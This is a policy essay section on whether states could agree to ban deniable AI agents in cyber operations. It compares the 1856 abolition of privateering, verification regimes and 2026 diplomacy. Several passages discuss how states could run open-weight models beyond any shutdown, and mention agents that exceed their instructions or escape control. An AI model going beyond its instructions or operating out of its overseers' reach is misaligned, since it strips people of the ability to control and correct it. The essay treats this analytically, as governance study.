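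Deniability matters mainly because it lowers p. Suppose the members of a ban cause 80 per cent of the harm a state suffers. If they all keep their promise, p is 0.8. If three quarters of the banned activity continues because nobody can prove who is behind it, p falls to 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2. The Britain-like state, which would join only if p were above 0.6, then refuses too.

Governments could not estimate these numbers with confidence, because they do not know about every intrusion they have suffered and their intelligence services have an interest in overrating their own agents. The condition is still useful for comparing the motives of 1856, because they affect different terms in it.

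### What states could trade

The 1856 bargain worked partly because everyone could see whether Britain was keeping its side, since a neutral merchant knew whether British cruisers had seized his cargo.

Today the most obvious thing to offer is computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese organisations rent time on in foreign data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was the most advanced one China could buy under licence. In principle, Washington could relax these limits in return for a Chinese promise to stop using deniable agents.

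China could count the chips as they arrived, but the United States could judge China's compliance only from the intrusions it detected. The offer may also be losing value, since Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own supply. The United States would be giving up part of its lead in AI, which Bessent described as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A government that believes this is unlikely to make that trade for a promise it cannot check.

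A trade with smaller states looks easier to arrange. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, to give countries a basic level of computing power (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Donors could reserve access to these pools for states that renounced deniable agents and policed their own data centres, although the summit did not propose this. Most of these states have few agents to give up, but their membership would still be useful, as Portugal's was in the 1850s, because attackers might otherwise work from their territory.

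Members could also warn each other about new vulnerabilities. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the UN Security Council in September for secure channels through which governments and the operators of critical infrastructure could share them (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). If only members received the warnings, this would give outsiders a reason to join, just as the cargo rules did in 1856. But a member that secretly kept its agents could use warnings about unrepaired vulnerabilities to choose targets.

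States may also get what they want without accepting a ban. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the United States and China agreed in September to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. If states today adopted a rule against separate agreements, like the one adopted at Paris, they would have to withhold crisis communications from states that kept their proxies, which would endanger everyone.

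A reciprocal ban would also be difficult to apply to deniable agents. Lawfare quotes Palmerston as willing to abolish privateering towards powers that accepted "the same Engagement towards us". Britain could make that distinction at sea because it knew which government had licensed a privateer. A state attacked by an anonymous agent cannot tell whether the agent's sponsor has joined the ban, so it does not know whether it may retaliate in kind.

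An exchange of concessions could therefore persuade states that want computing power and have little use for covert agents, but it is much less likely to persuade the United States or China.

### Disarming a rival

Lemnitzer argues that Britain wanted the ban to take privateers away from the United States. The modern United States resembles Britain in that its companies own a great deal that foreign agents could steal or damage. But unlike the 1856 ban, which left the Royal Navy alone, a ban on all deniable agents would cover American intelligence services whenever they hid their part in an operation. If those agents are worth 70 to the United States and it loses 100 to foreign agents, a ban that prevents a fifth of those losses would leave it worse off by 50, even if it conceded nothing else.

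American negotiators could try to limit the ban to contractors and criminal groups. Russia and China could then object, much as Pierce and Marcy did in the 1850s, that the treaty would disarm states that rely on private hackers and leave the best-funded intelligence services unrestricted. If they proposed extending the ban to those services, the United States would probably refuse, as Britain refused the Marcy amendment.

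North Korea would be even harder to persuade. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and little of its own economy depends on the internet. If such a state loses only 5 to foreign agents and gains 60 from its own, even a perfect ban would leave it 55 worse off, so the other members would have to offer it something worth more than that.

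A state may propose a ban because it wants to disarm a rival, but the ban will work only if the rival agrees to it or finds its agents much less useful. In 1856, closing ports to privateers helped make them less useful.

### Whether government services would replace proxies

Governments with capable cyber services might stop needing contractors and criminals, much as large navies reduced the need for privateers. In his Aspen Digital article, Devin Lynch recommends that the US Congress reserve offensive cyber operations for government employees, with contractors only in support. He also favours a separate US Cyber Force, which a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) described in detail in June 2026. Lynch points out that governments have already broken up criminal networks such as Emotet and LockBit by obtaining warrants, working with allies and bringing private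 experts into official operations.

AI agents make the case stronger. A shortage of trained staff is one of the main reasons states hire contractors. Agents did most of the tactical work in the campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, so a service that can run hundreds of them may no longer need a criminal group's labour. It would also have fewer outsiders who might sell its secrets or talk after an arrest abroad.

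But a state can replace its proxies without giving up deniability. When naval captains took over the work of privateers, they did it openly, which made the government's part in a capture even clearer. An intelligence service that takes over from contractors can run its AI agents as they would, from servers rented in a false name. The victims might notice no difference, just as Northern shipowners in the American Civil War gained little when the Confederacy turned from privateers to commissioned raiders such as the *Alabama*.

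Weaker states would also have reason to keep their contractors. Egloff notes that governments can buy services to get a quick start in hacking, including attacks that exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers. A country that cannot train or keep its own hackers would lose more by renouncing private help than one with a large hacking service of its own.

Even the United States, with one of the most capable services, is moving in the other direction. In *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026) connect the August memorandum on private cyber operations with a March strategy that called on the government to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. In *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, Harding (2026) describes the programme as long expected and as a signal to adversaries, but thinks much depends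 on how much risk companies will accept.

Better government cyber services would probably reduce the use of freelance hackers, which could make operations more disciplined. But better services give states almost no reason to renounce AI agents that those services run in secret.

### Agents that harm their own sponsor

If a state's agents do it more harm than good, it may stop using them without any treaty. Suppose they steal information worth 30 but cause 50 in damage through accidents at home, retaliation and quarrels with allies. Their net value to the state, V, is then −20, and the state is better off stopping even if no other government does.

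England acted in this way against its own pirates in Asia. According to Egloff, other rulers associated English pirates with the English East India Company, and the Mughal emperor asked the company for protection from them. The company in turn demanded help from the Royal Navy. The government offered incentives to pirates, changed colonial law to close the markets for stolen goods, and sent the navy to destroy pirate bases. It needed no promises from other states, because the pirates were damaging a valuable English business.

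Russia briefly did something similar in January 2022, when it announced that it had arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil at the request of the United States. Cooperation largely ended after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The episode shows that a government can act against hackers it has long tolerated, and that its reasons for doing so can disappear quickly.

A serious accident may not be enough to make a state stop. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft also reported an attack. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Russia denied responsibility and did not give up destructive hacking. Most of the damage had fallen on foreigners, who could not make Russia pay for it.

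The main weakness of misconduct as a motive is that the sponsor of a deniable agent suffers for the agent's mistakes only if the victim identifies the sponsor or the damage reaches the sponsor's own territory. On 24 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned the Security Council that AI could become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Sponsors suffer less from their agents' misconduct when that alibi succeeds more often.

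However, deniability can also increase the harm to states. Lawfare argues that a government that discovers a private intruder may be unable to tell whether the intruder is gathering evidence for a company or working for a foreign state. The government may assume the worst and respond to an attack that nobody planned. An AI agent that goes beyond its instructions could quickly cause the same confusion, and its sponsor would have to admit owning it to explain the mistake.

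States are most likely to give up deniable AI agents they cannot control, because such an agent could attack the sponsoring state's own networks, and denying involvement would not protect the state from that. They have less reason to give up a reliable agent that harms only foreigners.

### Whether closed ports could work again

Foreign ports made American privateers less valuable, without American consent, by refusing to admit their prizes. In the illustration, the America-like state would join on the original terms if V fell from 60 to below 44. Governments might try to make deniable AI agents less valuable in the same way, by cutting off their access to computing power, hosting and payments.

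The method could work against agents that use a commercial model, because the company that runs the model can close the attacker's account. In the Paris Call, a November 2026 declaration on AI safety, developers promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use (full text in Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Governments can also restrict access to the large numbers of chips that companies need to train the most capable models.

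Payment controls would hinder agents that steal for profit. North Korea has to turn stolen cryptocurrency into money it can spend, so an exchange that refuses the funds acts much like a harbour that refuses a privateer's prize. The controls would do little against spies, who work for a salary and do not have to sell what they steal.

Open-weight models are a much larger gap. A developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can download and run it. A hypothetical model with 400 billion weights, each stored in one byte, would be a 400-gigabyte file. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take just under an hour, and it would fit in the memory of a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. An intelligence service could run copies in its own building, where no foreign company or government could switch them off.

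The signatories of the Paris Call partly recognised this. The developers' promise covers only operations "within their control". They acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but they wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight models and did not promise to stop publishing them. Even if publication stopped now, people would keep the copies they already had.

An agent also depends less on foreign help than a privateer did, because it can send stolen files home in minutes. Its sponsor needs foreign servers mainly to hide where the attack comes from, so other governments have less power to interfere. If hosting companies in most countries checked their customers' identities and kept records, attackers would have to use their own country's networks more often or break into other people's computers first. The agents would still work, but investigators would have a better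 chance of tracing them.

Another drawback of chip restrictions is that a country that cannot buy advanced chips can try to make them, whereas an American shipowner could not build his own harbour in France. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind. Even so, the restrictions do more to slow the training of new models than to prevent a state from using one it already has.

A modern equivalent of the closed ports would mainly make covert operations easier to trace and some kinds of theft less profitable. That could help a ban that some states had already joined, but it would not force a large state to join.

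### What other treaties could verify

A member of a ban could also cheat, keeping its own agents while benefiting from the others' restraint. Let d be the chance that the others prove it, and F the penalty they then impose. A state gains by cheating if V, the value of its agents, is greater than dF. With a penalty of 100, a state whose agents are worth 20 has a reason to keep its promise only if d is above 20 per cent, and one whose agents are worth 60 only if d is above 60 per cent. Such cheating was barely a problem in 1856, because privateers carried government commissions.

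The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up a very large weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Governments negotiated over inspections from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft agreement. American officials argued that inspectors would miss violations because legitimate laboratories use much of the same equipment as weapons programmes. They also argued that inspections might expose commercial secrets and biodefence research.

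Both objections apply even more strongly to AI agents. A spy agency and a software company can run the same model on the same kind of server, so an inspector who found the model would learn very little. To find a banned operation, the inspector would need to read the agency's instructions and logs, which would also reveal its lawful operations, and no major power is likely to allow that.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had more success. Governments declared their stockpiles and destroyed them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. The last declared stocks had been destroyed by July 2023. Inspectors can visit and measure stockpiles and chemical plants, but a copied model leaves them nothing comparable to count.

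The OPCW had more difficulty with secret attacks. After someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent but did not say who had used it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In 2020, however, OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three chemical attacks in 2017. An international body can therefore sometimes decide who was responsible, even when the accused government denies it.

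The laboratory result in the Skripal case at least proved that someone had used a banned weapon. A computer intrusion may not prove that anyone used an AI agent, because human hackers can break in with the same tools. If a treaty banned only AI agents, the victim would have to show both that an agent carried out the attack and that a state sent it. If the treaty banned the attack itself, whether people or software carried it out, the victim would not have to show that an agent was involved.

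Barack Obama and Xi Jinping tried that approach in September 2015. Each promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial advantage. The agreement provided for no inspections. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in intrusions by groups based in China, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought that Chinese military reforms, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure had all contributed. In December 2018, when American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers, US officials accused China of breaking its promise.

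The 2015 agreement is some evidence that states will restrain their hackers for their own reasons, since Xi was already tightening control over China's cyber forces. It is weaker evidence that the promise itself worked. Outsiders could not be sure whether the hackers had stopped, chosen other targets or become better at hiding.

A body that investigated particular attacks, as the OPCW did in Syria, would be easier for states to accept than routine inspections. Victims could give it their records, and AI companies could add the logs of any account involved. This would increase the chance of catching a state that used a commercial model, but states would probably switch to open-weight models. The body would also need members willing to punish a powerful government on uncertain evidence.

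### Diplomacy in 2026

Governments negotiated a good deal about AI in the autumn of 2026, mostly about how companies build and test powerful models. None of the main initiatives would ban deniable agents.

The Paris Call comes closest in its membership to a first step like the 1856 Declaration. The Dutch government's list has nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States and China are not on it. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, the Canadian prime minister's office listed six governments and ten companies and said that others could still join.

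The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to work on common evaluation methods and to share information about serious cyber incidents. They also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. These measures could help investigators, but the signatories did not promise to give up covert operations. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. It has no penalties and reserves no important benefit for members. A government loses very little by staying out, unlike in 1856, when outsiders had a trading interest in joining.

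Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had gone somewhat further in September. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". The United States and China were not among them either. The leaders wanted companies to test models before release and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Such tests can show whether a model can break into a network, but not which government later uses it to do so.

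Washington and Beijing have preferred to deal with each other directly. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans for a dialogue in Shenzhen, where the two governments would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents. The channel could be valuable if an agent escaped everyone's control, but it would be awkward for a government whose covert agent had caused the incident, because an early warning could reveal its ownership of the agent.

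After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither side would launch a major military operation without a person involved. The agreement would not rule out an espionage campaign like the one in 2025, in which people chose the targets and approved the main steps. But it could make it harder for either government to blame a major attack on an agent acting alone, since both would have promised human control.

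Guterres made the most ambitious proposal when he urged UN members, in Barbados on 23 November, to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that governments could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. In September he said that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated, "unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The same criticism would apply to a promise to stop using deniable agents.

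A narrower ban would have a better chance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Security Council in September that governments should start with limited agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States could also agree to ban attacks on hospitals by deniable agents. If such attacks do a state 10 units of harm and its own ability to make them is worth only 1, it would join a ban that prevented a fifth of the harm, because it would gain 2 units and give up 1. Weak verification matters less when a state has little use for what it renounces. But such a ban would leave states free to use deniable agents for spying, which they value much more.
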